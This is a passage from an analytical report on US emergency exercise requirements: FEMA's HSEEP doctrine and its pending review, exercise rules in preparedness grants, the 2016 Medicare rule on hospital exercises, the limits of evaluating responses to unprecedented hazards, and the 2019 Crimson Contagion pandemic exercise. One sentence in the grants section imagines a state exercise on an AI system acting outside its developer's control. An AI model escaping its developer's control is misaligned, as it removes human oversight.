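Advice on how to run such an exercise would probably take longer. The 2007 edition appeared a year after the federal report on Katrina, and the 2013 edition two years after PPD-8. Both documents concerned preparedness in general, so FEMA might be even slower to respond to a single new danger.

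The 2007 change is also weaker evidence of adaptability than it looks. DHS could extend the method from terrorism to floods and chemical leaks without altering its fundamentals because cities already had procedures for those hazards, and evaluators could compare what crews did with what the procedures required. Unprecedented hazards have no such procedures, even if one is allowed to write one's own capability for them.

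Prevention exercises are a closer precedent. Players try to discover and stop an attack before it happens, so evaluators have to judge intelligence analysis and information sharing rather than the work of crews in the field. DHS thought these exercises different enough to need a fifth volume, which was still a draft in 2007, and later incorporated the material into the single 2013 document. FEMA could write similar guidance for another unusual hazard, but it would need people who understood that hazard. When DHS wrote about prevention, intelligence analysis was already an established profession.

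### The review due in 2026

In the 2020 edition of *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, FEMA writes that its National Exercise Division reviews the doctrine "every six years, or as needed". The six years ended in early 2026, but by the beginning of October there was no public sign of a review, a draft or a formal delay. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Doctrine* (2020) is the 2020 text, although its file name includes "2 2 25", which could be mistaken for the date of a newer edition.

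FEMA may have kept its commitment, since a review can end without a new edition and "as needed" leaves the timing open. But the agency asked for public suggestions in 2019, and a similar request would have been hard to miss. In June 2026, it proposed extending its existing forms for exercise reports and preparedness plans, with comments accepted until August 17 (Federal Register, 2026). If FEMA were about to rewrite the doctrine, it would more likely have proposed new forms, or at least mentioned coming changes.

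FEMA has some reason to wait before issuing a new edition. The White House has been reconsidering PPD-8, and if the directive changed, a new edition could be out of date within months. The current national exercise cycle also ends this year. FEMA's *2023–2026 Principals' Exercise Priorities*, which guides that cycle, needed approval from the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and its successor may need it too.

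FEMA may also lack the staff. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that more than 4,300 employees left the agency in fiscal year 2025, 55% more than the year before. FEMA officials said the agency had lost institutional knowledge as a result. FEMA also rescinded its strategic plan in 2025 and had not replaced it when GAO reported in August 2026. The departure figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many people left the National Exercise Division.

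FEMA closed its Individual and Community Preparedness Division in September 2025, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster*, 2026). By February 2026, the agency had also suspended all activities of its National Training and Education Division that didn't directly support the soccer World Cup (FEMA, 2026).

Besides the current National Level Exercise, FEMA held an exercise in May called Silent Echo, in which headquarters staff rehearsed for a Category 2 hurricane in Louisiana with the Red Cross, the National Guard and others (CBS News, *Top FEMA official Bob Fenton says "we're ready for hurricane season"*, 2026). In December 2025, FEMA was still advertising courses for planners whose exercises follow HSEEP. A June 2026 grant notice still lists the National Preparedness Directorate, which has housed the exercise division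 (FEMA, 2026). The division probably survives in some form, but none of this indicates that anyone there is working on the doctrine. If a review began in October 2026 and took as long as the last one, the new edition would appear around May 2027.

That edition might also have a narrower scope. In late September 2026, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services", meant to protect people and property and keep operations going. Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission*, reported that the definition took effect immediately. The 2020 doctrine invites businesses and other outside groups into every stage of the work. If FEMA rewrote it around emergency services, planners would find less guidance for a hazard that software engineers, rather than firefighters, would have to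 stop. The new definition doesn't forbid exercises on new hazards, though, and the statute still requires FEMA's national program to consider emerging threats.

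## Exercise rules attached to federal preparedness grants

A state's duty to follow the doctrine comes mainly from federal grants, and a new edition is unlikely to change that. DHS publishes each grant's terms in a notice, FEMA adds detailed rules in a manual, and a state that accepts an award agrees to follow both. A state that turned the money down would not have to give FEMA an exercise plan or a report.

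The larger of the two main grants, the Homeland Security Grant Program, pays for terrorism preparedness and has $1.064 billion available, according to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026). The Emergency Management Performance Grant covers every kind of hazard and helps pay emergency managers' salaries. It has $337.25 million available, according to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Emergency Management Performance Grant Program* (2026), and most recipients must cover at least half the cost of the work. DHS expects to make 56 awards under each grant, one for every state and territory.

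### What recipients must do

The table gives the main exercise rules from FEMA's *Preparedness Grants Manual* (2026), with FEMA's own verbs in quotation marks.

| Subject | Homeland Security Grant Program | Emergency Management Performance Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise program | Recipients "will" maintain one in line with HSEEP | FEMA calls a progressive program consistent with HSEEP "required" |
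| Priorities | Recipients "should" document them | Recipients "must" document them |
| Multi-year plan | "Must" reach FEMA by April 30 each year, and "should" cover at least three years | "Must" reach FEMA before January 31 each year |
| After-action report and improvement plan | "Must" reach FEMA within 90 days | "Must" reach FEMA within 90 days |
| FEMA's report template | "Highly encouraged" | FEMA offers a sample |
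| After a major disaster | A state can send its report on the real event instead | A state can ask for an exemption from a scheduled exercise |

Recipients of the performance grant must also list every exercise it pays for in an annual work plan and report progress each quarter. Everyone whose salary comes from the grant must complete one of two sets of courses, both of which include a course on exercises. FEMA doesn't list exercises among the sections it changed for fiscal year 2026, so recipients probably followed much the same rules under its *Preparedness Grants Manual* (2025).

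FEMA requires states to submit a plan and a report, but says only that the exercises it pays for "should" follow HSEEP. The exercise rules don't require a minimum number of exercises or any particular type. FEMA encourages states to send reports on large functional and full-scale exercises and on tabletops that validate critical plans, but discourages reports on local drills.

That preference keeps FEMA from receiving a report on every small drill, such as a fire crew practicing putting up a tent. It also means that FEMA would probably never see the result of Central City's November drill, the first test of the city's new radio channel. The city would receive its share of the grant money through the state, which sends the reports to FEMA.

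The 90 days run from the end of "the single exercise or progressive series". Under that wording, if a state treated three years of exercises as one series, the 90 days would start only when the last exercise ended. FEMA probably means shorter series, but it doesn't say how long a series may last.

DHS's one firm requirement on content is that any exercise paid for with the performance grant "shall" include objectives on sending public alerts through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System, the federal system for emergency messages. Players should practice deciding whether to send an alert, writing it, getting approval and sending it. This would have suited Central City, whose duty officer couldn't get an alert approved in time. The requirement also applies to exercises it fits less well, such as a tabletop on clearing debris a month after a flood.

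In the same notice, DHS says recipients "should" write after-action reports on exercises that test alerts. In its manual, FEMA says they "must" write reports, so a cautious state would follow the manual.

### "HSEEP compliance" in the 2000s

Recipients once had to meet a broader standard. In the 2007 edition, DHS defined "HSEEP compliance" by four requirements, and it expected organizations that held exercises with its grants to meet them. Each one has a weaker counterpart today:

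| Requirement in 2007 | Rule in fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hold a planning workshop every year and maintain a multi-year schedule | Submit the multi-year plan every year; FEMA assumes a workshop but checks only the plan |
| Plan and conduct exercises according to the manual | Keep a program in line with HSEEP; individual exercises "should" follow it |
| Submit a properly formatted after-action report and improvement plan | Submit both within 90 days; the format is optional |
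| Track corrective actions and carry them out | No separate rule |

The last row matters most. Following HSEEP still includes tracking corrective actions, but FEMA's exercise rules don't require a state to report whether it completed any. The old rule didn't guarantee completion either, as the federal government's record after TOPOFF 4 showed, but it gave auditors something to check.

### What the money buys

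Grant rules give states good reasons to hold exercises regularly. The rules require a schedule every winter, and an emergency manager can cite the grant to protect an exercise from budget cuts. States can also benefit from admitting faults, because FEMA lets recipients use after-action reports to justify their spending priorities. DHS divides the performance grant by population, so a state doesn't lose its share by reporting that an exercise went badly.

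The rules do much less to make exercises difficult. Suppose one state holds a two-hour tabletop on a familiar flood, finds two minor faults and sends in its report a month later, within the deadline. Another state holds a chemical-release exercise without warning the players and finds 30 faults. Its agencies argue over who should fix them, and its report arrives on day 100, after the deadline, although the state has learned far more than the first.

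A state could also list the same radio fault in its improvement plan three years in a row and meet the deadline every time. FEMA could make this harder by asking each state to name one earlier corrective action that its latest exercise tested and give the result, which would add perhaps a paragraph to the report.

One DHS performance measure may even discourage hard exercises. Under the Homeland Security Grant Program, DHS uses states' own assessments to measure how much high-priority capabilities change from year to year. If a state learned from a difficult exercise that it had been overrating itself, correcting its rating would look like a decline in capability.

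FEMA also doesn't appear to spend much on examining the exercise documents it receives. In its June Federal Register notice, it estimates that the whole collection costs the federal government $80,054 a year. With 471 expected submissions, that is about $170 each, compared with about $2,700 each for the governments that prepare them. Unless FEMA pays for the analysis from another budget, its staff can't be reading many of these reports closely.

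### What the auditors examined

Inspectors have audited the Homeland Security Grant Program many times, but the largest summary of their work has little to say about exercises. For DHS OIG's *Analysis of Recurring Audit Recommendations Could Improve FEMA's Oversight of HSGP* (2016), the inspector general's staff went back through 58 audits from fiscal years 2009 to 2014, when FEMA allocated $7.6 billion under the program. The audits contained 490 recommendations. The staff analyzed 448 that dealt with recurring problems and that FEMA had resolved:

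| Subject | Recurring recommendations | Resolved by a permanent change to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic goals and objectives | 61 | 49 |
| Preparedness capabilities and assessments | 54 | 34 |
| Allocating and spending grants | 59 | 2 |
| Monitoring local recipients | 75 | 2 |
| Financial management, reporting and costs | 93 | 0 |
| Procurement and property | 106 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 87 |

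Financial management and procurement account for 199 of the 448 recommendations (44%). None of the six categories is specifically for exercises. Auditors may have criticized a state's exercises under capabilities and assessments, but the summary doesn't give a count. The figures are good evidence of weak bookkeeping and oversight, but they don't show whether the exercises were useful.

According to the audit, FEMA resolved 361 of the recommendations with fixes for individual recipients, even though other recipients had the same problems. It resolved 87 through permanent changes and credited 83 of those to the THIRA. But FEMA hadn't introduced the permanent changes in response to the audits, and the inspectors didn't test whether the changes helped.

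The inspectors blamed unclear responsibilities and a lack of procedures for analyzing trends. Staff in one of the two responsible offices didn't know their charter gave them this job. FEMA agreed to write a plan for it by the end of 2016. In December 2014, Congress had already repealed the requirement for annual reviews of state grants.

### Burden and comparable data

A state official could fairly complain about duplication, because the two grants have deadlines three months apart for what can be the same multi-year plan. Recipients of either grant also have to assess their capabilities every year and repeat the THIRA every three years. In a small office, writing all this may take staff away from work such as replacing radios. DHS recognizes the general problem, since it encourages states to ask local applicants for less information, but that advice concerns applications rather than exercise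 reports.

FEMA justifies the paperwork by saying that standardized reports help the country track its progress. In the Federal Register notice, the agency says the wider preparedness system allows a "direct and defensible assessment of progress". If comparable reports showed that 20 states had trouble approving public alerts, FEMA could write one guide for all of them, and a state with a good solution could share it.

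FEMA doesn't set the requirements that would make the reports comparable. The template is optional, and jurisdictions set many of their own targets. States also have some choice over which exercises to report, so improved results could mean that responses got better or just that states reported more of the exercises that went well. A single deadline and a short mandatory form would probably work better for both states and FEMA than the current rules, since states would write less and FEMA could compare the results.

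### The grants in late 2026

DHS didn't expect to open applications for the fiscal year 2026 performance grant until June 15, 2026, or to make awards until September 11. The three-year period for spending the money began with the fiscal year in October 2025, so nearly a year of it would be over before recipients received any. Few emergency managers could commit to a full-scale exercise before then unless their state could pay up front.

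FEMA (2026) published notices for seven preparedness programs on June 24, with more than $1.5 billion available in total. The Homeland Security Grant Program was among them, and DHS planned to make its awards by September 30.

Recipients must spend at least 30% of the state and urban-area money from that program on five national priorities, including at least 10% on border and immigration enforcement and 3% on election security. DHS lists exercises as an "enduring need" with no minimum share, not as a national priority. An exercise can still count toward a priority if its subject falls under one. DHS's examples include cybersecurity exercises and joint training exercises with Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Recipients can't spend any of the $85.5 million for Operation Stonegarden, the program's border-security component, on exercises.

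Every project that uses the state or urban-area money must also help prepare for terrorism, though it may help with other hazards too. Central City could charge its chemical exercise to this grant if the crews were also preparing for a chemical attack. Otherwise the performance grant would fit better. Similarly, a state that wanted an exercise on an AI system acting outside its developer's control could emphasize how the exercise would help against a terrorist cyberattack, or apply for the performance grant, whose national priorities this year are extreme weather and readiness.

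The most disputed new condition concerns elections and is unrelated to exercises. DHS said it would withhold 20% of each homeland security award until the recipient proved that it had met new election rules. States would have to submit plans to replace voting machines that count votes from bar codes or QR codes, audit at least 5% of ballots by hand and check their voter rolls against a federal citizenship database. DHS called these "common-sense steps to protect U.S. elections".

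Twenty-five states and the District of Columbia sued on July 23. They had been due more than $740 million, of which DHS would have withheld at least $148 million (The Straits Times, *US states sue Trump administration for conditioning disaster funds on election changes*, 2026). They also objected to immigration conditions and to terms that would let DHS end a grant at any time for any reason (Casey, *More than 24 states sue Trump administration*, 2026). States had already won permanent injunctions in two earlier cases over conditions on similar funding (Homeland Security News Wire, *States Challenge Trump’s Move to Tie Disaster Aid to Election, Immigration Policies*).

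A federal judge struck down the election conditions on September 28, ruling that FEMA had no authority to demand such changes in exchange for grants (Knutson, 2026, *Judge strikes down Trump’s bid to cut states’ anti-terror funds*). The government could still appeal.

Disputes like this make it risky to plan exercises several years ahead. A state that is short of money can postpone an exercise more easily than it can stop paying salaries. But FEMA's exercise rules allow for a real disaster and not for a late or withheld payment, so a state that canceled its full-scale exercise for lack of money would still have to submit a multi-year plan by April 30.

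## Exercises required of hospitals under the 2016 Medicare rule

A private hospital that takes no preparedness grant does not have to follow FEMA's grant rules. Giving up Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, or Medicaid, the federal and state program for people with low incomes, would be much harder. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees both programs, used that dependence by making regular exercises a condition of participating in them.

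The Social Security Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services set conditions to protect patients' health and safety, which hospitals must meet to take part in Medicare and Medicaid. CMS's *Emergency Preparedness Requirements for Medicare and Medicaid Participating Providers and Suppliers* (2016) added emergency preparedness to those conditions for 17 types of provider, including hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis centers. Each provider must have a risk assessment and emergency plan, policies and procedures, a communication plan, and a training and testing program.

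Earlier requirements were uneven. Hospitals had to have emergency power and lighting in some areas, but community mental health centers had no federal emergency preparedness requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementation Date Nears for HHS Emergency Preparedness (EP) Rule*, CMS called the existing mix of laws and accreditation standards a "regulatory patchwork" in its 2013 proposal. The Ebola cases of 2014 gave the agency another reason to act while it was still working on the rule.

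Providers had until November 15, 2017, to comply with the rule. They had to complete their first exercises by then, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS issues information on implementing emergency preparedness rule*.

### Two exercises a year

The hospital rule is section 482.15 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The text below follows the section as CMS amended it in 2019, as reproduced in *Hospital (and Transplant Program) Requirements* (2021), a guide from ASPR TRACIE, the health department's preparedness information center.

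| Duty | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Community exercise, every year | A full-scale exercise with the community or, if none is accessible, a functional exercise at the hospital |
| Second exercise, every year | Another exercise of either kind, a mock disaster drill, or a tabletop or workshop with a facilitator, a clinically relevant scenario and prepared questions |
| Follow-up | Analyze the response, keep records of all drills, tabletops and real emergencies, and revise the emergency plan "as needed" |

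Central City's hospital could meet the first requirement by receiving patients in the city's full-scale chemical exercise, and the second by holding a tabletop exercise about a power failure. If the city held no exercise that year, the hospital could run a functional exercise in its own command center instead.

A hospital that has to activate its emergency plan in a real emergency may skip its next required full-scale or functional exercise, but not its second exercise. *State Operations Manual Appendix Z* (2021), CMS's instructions for inspectors, gives the example of a hospital that holds its full-scale exercise in January 2020, has a real emergency in March and plans its second exercise for November. The hospital must still hold the November exercise, but it can skip the full-scale exercise due in January 2021.

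Letting an actual emergency replace an exercise is reasonable if the emergency strained the hospital. The hospital must document that it activated its emergency plan, for example with its alerts to staff, and must complete an after-action review. But the emergency doesn't have to resemble the exercise it replaces. A flood could excuse Central City's hospital from a chemical exercise, even if nobody had used the decontamination tent since the last chemical exercise.

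### What changed in 2019

CMS's *Regulatory Provisions To Promote Program Efficiency, Transparency, and Burden Reduction* (2019) relaxed the conditions and took effect that November. In its fact sheet, CMS (2019) called the changes "broad regulatory relief".

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the emergency program | Every year | Every two years, except in nursing homes |
| Staff training | Every year | Every two years, except in nursing homes |
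| Record in the emergency plan of efforts to contact officials | Required | Not required |
| Exercises for hospitals and other inpatient providers | Two a year | Two a year, with more choice over the second |
| Exercises for outpatient providers | Two a year | One a year |

Hospitals therefore kept the same number of exercises. CMS also changed the exemption for real emergencies. An earlier CMS notice, *Emergency Preparedness Rule*, had excused a facility from one exercise "for that year". If that meant the calendar year, an emergency in December would have excused few hospitals, because most would already have held their exercise. The new wording excuses a facility from its next exercise instead. In September 2020, CMS explained how this applied to the COVID-19 emergency, according to *CMS Issues Guidance Related to Emergency Preparedness Drill Exemption*, a notice from the American Society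 for Health Care Engineering.

The requirement has been stable since then. A November 2022 rule applied a similar condition to rural emergency hospitals, a new type of provider (ASPR TRACIE, 2023). In a February 2026 request to renew approval for the paperwork, CMS (2026) reported no change in the number of exercises for inpatient facilities and said the request wasn't associated with any new rulemaking. The parallel condition for outpatient rehabilitation centers was still in force in July 2026, according to *Condition of participation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

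### FEMA's vocabulary, with different meanings

In the 2016 rule, CMS referred providers to HSEEP for advice on planning workshops and multi-year schedules but did not require either. Its 2021 instructions for inspectors use HSEEP's definition of a functional exercise but link to the 2013 edition, which FEMA had replaced more than a year earlier.

CMS and FEMA differ most in their use of the term "full-scale exercise." CMS doesn't require hospitals to hold one as FEMA defines it. It accepts any operations-based exercise, including a drill, that tests the hospital's capabilities by simulating an emergency that would affect both the hospital and its community. CMS allows this because a large exercise with many agencies may be available only every three to five years. But a drill also qualifies as the second exercise, so the guidance, read literally, would let a hospital meet its annual requirement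 with two drills, provided the first involved the community.

CMS also uses "workshop" differently from FEMA. In FEMA's doctrine, people at a workshop produce something, such as a plan. CMS says it is following FEMA's guidelines but defines a workshop as a meeting or practice session that sets the strategy for an exercise program. The regulation then requires the workshop to include a narrated scenario and questions that challenge the emergency plan, which FEMA would call a tabletop exercise. If Central City's hospital spent a day writing a decontamination procedure with the fire department, FEMA would consider that a workshop, but CMS might not give the hospital credit for it.

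CMS also departs from the progressive approach by advising hospitals to vary both the scenario and the response processes they test from year to year. This discourages hospitals from repeating an easy fire drill every year, but it makes them less likely to retest their corrective actions, a problem FEMA had after TOPOFF 4.

Elsewhere in the same guidance, CMS suggests a better sequence, in which a hospital holds a tabletop exercise, corrects the gaps it finds, and uses a full-scale exercise to check whether the corrections were appropriate. The two exercises required each year could follow this sequence, but the rule does not oblige a hospital to connect them.

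A hospital doesn't have to set capability targets or rate its performance. It must base its exercises on its own risk assessment, but it can decide what a good result would be. CMS asks for after-action reports to cover at least five things: what was supposed to happen, what happened, what went well, what the facility could improve, and a plan with timelines for the improvements. This is close to FEMA's approach, except that CMS doesn't ask the hospital to name the person responsible for each improvement.

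### What inspectors look for

CMS calls its inspectors "surveyors". They check emergency preparedness when a provider first joins the programs, when it renews its certification and when someone complains, as part of the inspections they already make. Under the heading for exercises, tag E-0039, CMS tells them to:

- ask the hospital's leaders how managers and staff took part;
- ask for records of the exercises, such as the exercise plan and the after-action report;
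- if the hospital didn't join a community exercise, ask whom it contacted and why it couldn't take part;
- ask for the hospital's analysis and how it updated its emergency program as a result.

The third check still applies after the 2019 changes. The emergency plan no longer has to record the hospital's general contacts with officials, but the hospital still needs proof that it looked for a community exercise.

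A surveyor who follows these steps will probably catch a hospital that held no exercise, unless it forged the records. It is harder to tell whether a hospital fixed a fault. Suppose Central City's hospital reports that its nurses couldn't hear the decontamination crew on the radio. It adds the shared channel to its emergency plan and gives the surveyor the new page. The surveyor can confirm that the plan changed, but the emergency room's radio could be in a locked cabinet with a dead battery. The hospital's records would show the corrective action as complete even though nobody had validated it.

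When surveyors check training, CMS tells them to interview staff about emergency procedures. A surveyor could also ask the nurse on duty to call the decontamination crew on the shared channel. This would take a few minutes and go slightly beyond CMS's instructions, which only call for questions about what staff know.

Citation counts for tag E-0039 would be weak evidence for the same reason. A low count could mean that hospitals were holding demanding exercises and learning from them, or that they had become good at filing the required paperwork.

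In slides for providers, CMS (2019) states that a facility must comply with the rule to participate in Medicare, so a hospital that refused to hold exercises could lose the right to bill the program. CMS has good reason to use this power seldom, because cutting off a hospital over a missing tabletop report would harm the patients the rule is meant to protect. Hospital managers know this, so for minor failures, most of the pressure probably comes from the citation and the prospect of another inspection.

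### Costs and results

According to the Congressional Research Service, CMS estimated that the first year of the rule would take all providers more than 3 million hours and cost almost $280 million. In the February 2026 request, CMS put the annual cost at $401 million, even without nursing homes. The request gives the hours as 1,215,158 in one place and 1,251,158 in another, probably because someone transposed two digits.

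With either total, the newer estimate works out to more than $320 an hour, compared with about $93 in the first. Higher wages are unlikely to explain the difference, so CMS probably calculated the two estimates differently. Both cover plans, policies and training as well as exercises, so they don't show what an exercise alone costs a hospital.

CMS's request also appears to put the federal government's cost at $14.2 million a year. FEMA estimated that collecting exercise reports and preparedness plans would cost about $80,000, but the collections differ in size and purpose.

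Researchers could measure the rule's effect by comparing hospitals before and after 2017, but the difference might be small even if the rule worked well, because many hospitals already had to meet the standards of the Joint Commission, a private accrediting body. CMS, as quoted by ASHE, expected those hospitals to have emergency plans that complied with the new rule. The Congressional Research Service likewise thought the rule might not require hospitals to learn much that was new but could be more challenging for outpatient facilities. Researchers would do better to look for an effect at community mental health centers, which previously had no federal preparedness requirements.

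Evidence from nursing homes gives some reason for doubt. *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* is a retrospective cohort study of residents exposed to Hurricane Ian in September 2022. Residents' outcomes after the storm were associated with the timeliness of their home's last fire-safety inspection, which also covers emergency preparedness, but not with whether the home had passed. The study also cites audits in which homes often complied only on paper.

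These results don't apply directly to hospitals. The inspections covered much more than exercises, and homes with timely inspections may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their residents. Still, if compliance status doesn't show which homes protect people well, officials shouldn't treat a clean inspection as evidence of readiness.

Barnett, Knieser and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, wrote that the pandemic had highlighted critical weaknesses in preparedness, despite nearly two decades of federal funding for programs to encourage collaboration. They were writing about regional coalitions of health care organizations, which a federal grant program supports. But the Medicare rule had also applied for more than two years by then, so its exercises hadn't removed those weaknesses either. The weaknesses might have been worse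 without the grants or the rule, but the pandemic alone can't show whether they would have been.

### A payer with inspectors

The Medicare rule applies to organizations that a city or FEMA can't easily compel to hold exercises. CMS could require exercises because most hospitals take part in Medicare or Medicaid. Surveyors already visited these hospitals to check a long list of other conditions, so they could check emergency preparedness too. A separate inspection service for exercises would have cost much more and would probably have met more resistance.

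The rule applies only to facilities that participate in Medicare or Medicaid. Many outpatient facilities participate in neither, as the Congressional Research Service noted, and the rule generally doesn't apply to assisted living homes. CMS has no authority over local disaster agencies and holds the hospital solely responsible for compliance. Central City's fire department could therefore leave the hospital out of every exercise without breaking the rule, and the hospital would have to prove that it had asked to take part.

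To copy this model in another industry, a government would need a payer that companies depend on and inspectors who already have a reason to visit. A company that sells mainly to private customers, as an AI developer might, could have neither. Congress or a state legislature would then have to require the exercises by law and pay someone to check compliance.

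## Can an exercise test a response that does not yet exist?

A law can require an organization to hold exercises, but it can't supply a response for the players to rehearse. A critic could argue that FEMA's doctrine doesn't fit hazards for which nobody has a tested response:

1. Evaluators judge a response by comparing it with capability targets.
2. A capability target needs a task, a size and a time, and planners have to be able to state all three before the exercise.
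3. For some hazards, nobody can give a good reason for choosing any particular task, size or time.

If so, an organization facing such a hazard either can't hold an evaluated exercise or has to judge the players against a standard it made up.

Suppose a factory in Central City starts making a compound that nobody has ever spilled. The city could use records of past chlorine leaks to fill in the blanks in FEMA's sample target for chlorine, but no such records exist for the new compound, and the city doesn't know whether containing a spill would take foam, sand or something no fire department owns. It can't borrow a best practice either, because *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* reserves that term for techniques "solidly grounded in actual experience".

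### Exercises that need no target

One objection is that much of the doctrine concerns exercises that build plans. Central City could hold a workshop with the factory's chemists and write its first procedure for the compound. It could then play a game in which the vapor spreads slowly in one run and quickly in the next. Neither exercise would need a capability target.

FEMA's text is slightly less flexible than this suggests. It lists the Exercise Evaluation Guide among the usual documents for discussion-based exercises, and FEMA expects facilitators to keep the discussion focused on capability targets and critical tasks, among other things. But users may adapt the method, so the city could instead evaluate its workshop by whether the group wrote a procedure and listed what it doesn't know. For games, FEMA considers identifying the critical decision points a major factor in a successful evaluation.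 An evaluator can do that without a capability target by noting when a different choice would have changed the outcome.

The doctrine can be useful before a response exists, but a workshop or game would not show the city whether its new procedure would work. A workshop can produce a bad plan, and the game's rules would be guesses.

### Targets that an organization sets for itself

Organizations may choose their own capabilities and targets, so Central City could invent a capability called "containing novel compounds" and set a target, in the form FEMA asks for, of covering one spill with foam within 20 minutes.

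But being allowed to choose a number doesn't give the planners a reason to choose 20 minutes. The city could have checked its 15-minute deadline for the public alert against the wind speed and the distance to the school, but it has nothing to check the 20 minutes against. FEMA also wants a scenario to include the technical details needed to depict the conditions accurately, and the planners would have to invent those too. If they invent both the speed of the vapor and the deadline for stopping it, they can easily make the crew succeed without meaning to.

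Planners can still use an invented target to check whether the crew gets faster each year or whether the foam is stored too far away. A careful planner would label the target as a guess so that nobody later mistakes it for a safety limit.

The city can also justify some numbers without understanding the hazard. If the firefighters' air tanks last 30 minutes, a plan that keeps them beside the leak for 40 minutes is wrong for any toxic vapor. The limit comes from equipment the responders know well. The critic's claim that nobody can give a good reason for any number therefore holds only for numbers that depend on how the hazard behaves.

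### Tasks that serve any hazard

FEMA writes that critical tasks reflect what emergency managers "routinely plan for" and apply broadly across threats and hazards. It similarly defines capabilities-based planning as a way to prepare for many dangers with limited money. Central City has to warn people, close roads, inform the public and settle who is in charge, whatever chemical is in the tank. If its staff can reach 8,000 people in 15 minutes, the city is better prepared for the new compound than a city that needs an hour, and evaluators can check this with an ordinary guide.

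This objection defends a large part of the evaluated exercise. It works less well for the alert's content, because the right instruction depends on the hazard. People may be safer indoors if the vapor passes quickly and safer elsewhere if it seeps into buildings and stays there. Staff who don't know which applies could send the wrong advice in 14 minutes and still meet their target.

Shared tasks can also depend on assumptions that nobody notices until the hazard changes. Bringing officials together in an emergency operations center is sensible for a chemical leak across town, but during a respiratory disease outbreak they could infect one another.

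Most of these tasks, such as warning people, don't themselves end the emergency. An evaluator might give Central City a P, FEMA's top rating, for every shared task even if nobody knows how to stop the vapor leak.

A narrower version of the critic's argument is sound. Evaluators can rate much of what players do about an unfamiliar hazard, but if nobody has a tested method for a step, its rating shows only how closely the players followed a guess.

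### A town that does everything right

Suppose the factory's chemists recommend a foam they have tested in a laboratory on a few grams of the compound. Central City buys a truckload, writes a procedure and trains its crew. Over three years, it holds a drill, a functional exercise and a full-scale exercise. The crew covers a pool of colored water in 16 minutes, four minutes faster than the target, and the evaluators correctly give it a P.

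When the real tank later leaks, the crew covers the spill in 15 minutes, its best time yet, but vapor keeps rising through the foam.

The evaluators made no mistake in any of the three exercises. FEMA writes that capability targets can measure "how effectively a plan meets the goal" as well as how well people carry it out. Because the exercises used colored water, the evaluators could measure only how well people performed. To learn whether the foam works, someone would have had to pour it over a large quantity of the real compound at a test site. Adding more fire engines to the exercise would not replace that test. Three years of top ratings might have made it harder to persuade the city council to pay for the test.

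If the foam fails, the number of people harmed depends on what else the city rehearsed. If residents have already left, the city may lose only the factory. But if the incident commander told them to stay indoors because the foam had worked in every exercise, they may still be there when the vapor arrives.

Although an exercise can't show that the foam works, it can test how the city responds if the foam fails. A small change to the script would have allowed this. Eighteen minutes into the full-scale exercise, a controller could have announced that the vapor was still rising. The crew would have had to notice the failure and withdraw before its air ran out, and the commander would have had to order an evacuation. Evaluators could have timed each step against defensible limits.

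### Plans that reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke argued in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organizations write some disaster plans without any basis in experience, and that these plans serve mainly to reassure people that the danger is under control. He called them "fantasy documents", a term Birkland later used in his article on lessons learned.

Clarke's argument is a serious reply to the objections above. Even if the city can hold an exercise on its foam procedure, using its own target and tasks that apply to any hazard, it might be worse off afterward. A written procedure is harder to doubt after 200 people have watched a crew carry it out ahead of schedule, and the mayor may then approve houses closer to the factory.

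There is little evidence on how often this happens. The earlier study of emergency medicine residents suggests the effect is possible, but it did not concern an unprecedented hazard.

Exercises can also expose an unfounded plan, because officials who have to act on it may discover that it depends on equipment nobody ordered or a decision nobody has the authority to make. This depends largely on whether the exercise planners let the plan fail. If controllers always announce that the foam has worked, the exercise will reassure people even if the foam would fail in a real emergency. The exercise is more likely to unsettle players if they have to ask whether the foam worked and are sometimes told that it didn't.

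FEMA puts "assumptions and artificialities" on the agenda of the first planning meeting, but its description of the after-action report doesn't mention them. Central City's planners would have to add their own sentence, such as "Controllers assumed that the foam works." Without it, a reader who sees a P for containment can't tell that nobody tested containment.

### Crimson Contagion

In August 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held a four-day functional exercise on a severe influenza pandemic. Federal agencies had written plans for this hazard but had practiced for it less than for hurricanes or earthquakes. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health care organizations.

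In the scenario, tourists caught a new strain of H7N9 bird flu in China and carried it around the world. Exercise play began 47 days after the first US case. Forecasters in the scenario expected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

The planners supplied the medical facts, and the players worked on the organization around them:

| Part of the response | What the scenario assumed | What players could test |
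|---|---|---|
| Drugs | One existing class of antiviral drugs works against the virus | How states request supplies from federal stockpiles |
| Vaccine | Stockpiled vaccine doesn't match the virus but can serve as a first dose, and manufacturers are developing a matched one | Who should get the first doses, and how to pay for more |
| Detection | The virus has a name, and the government has declared a public health emergency | How agencies share data and brief the White House |
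| Leadership | HHS leads the response, as federal plans provide | Whether other agencies and the states know what that means |

Players therefore couldn't find out whether the stockpiled vaccine would protect anyone, but they did test the government's ability to distribute it and found serious problems.

HHS was supposed to lead, but it had no way to assign tasks to other departments and no ready money to reimburse them. Participants were also unsure which of two presidential directives applied. The newer one let a department such as HHS take charge, while the older one gave the role to the Secretary of Homeland Security. At a seminar in May, senior officials had affirmed that HHS would write a single briefing for the National Security Council. On the second day of the exercise, FEMA's staff fell back on their routine and also sent the council a briefing of their own, in FEMA's usual format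 and with some different information.

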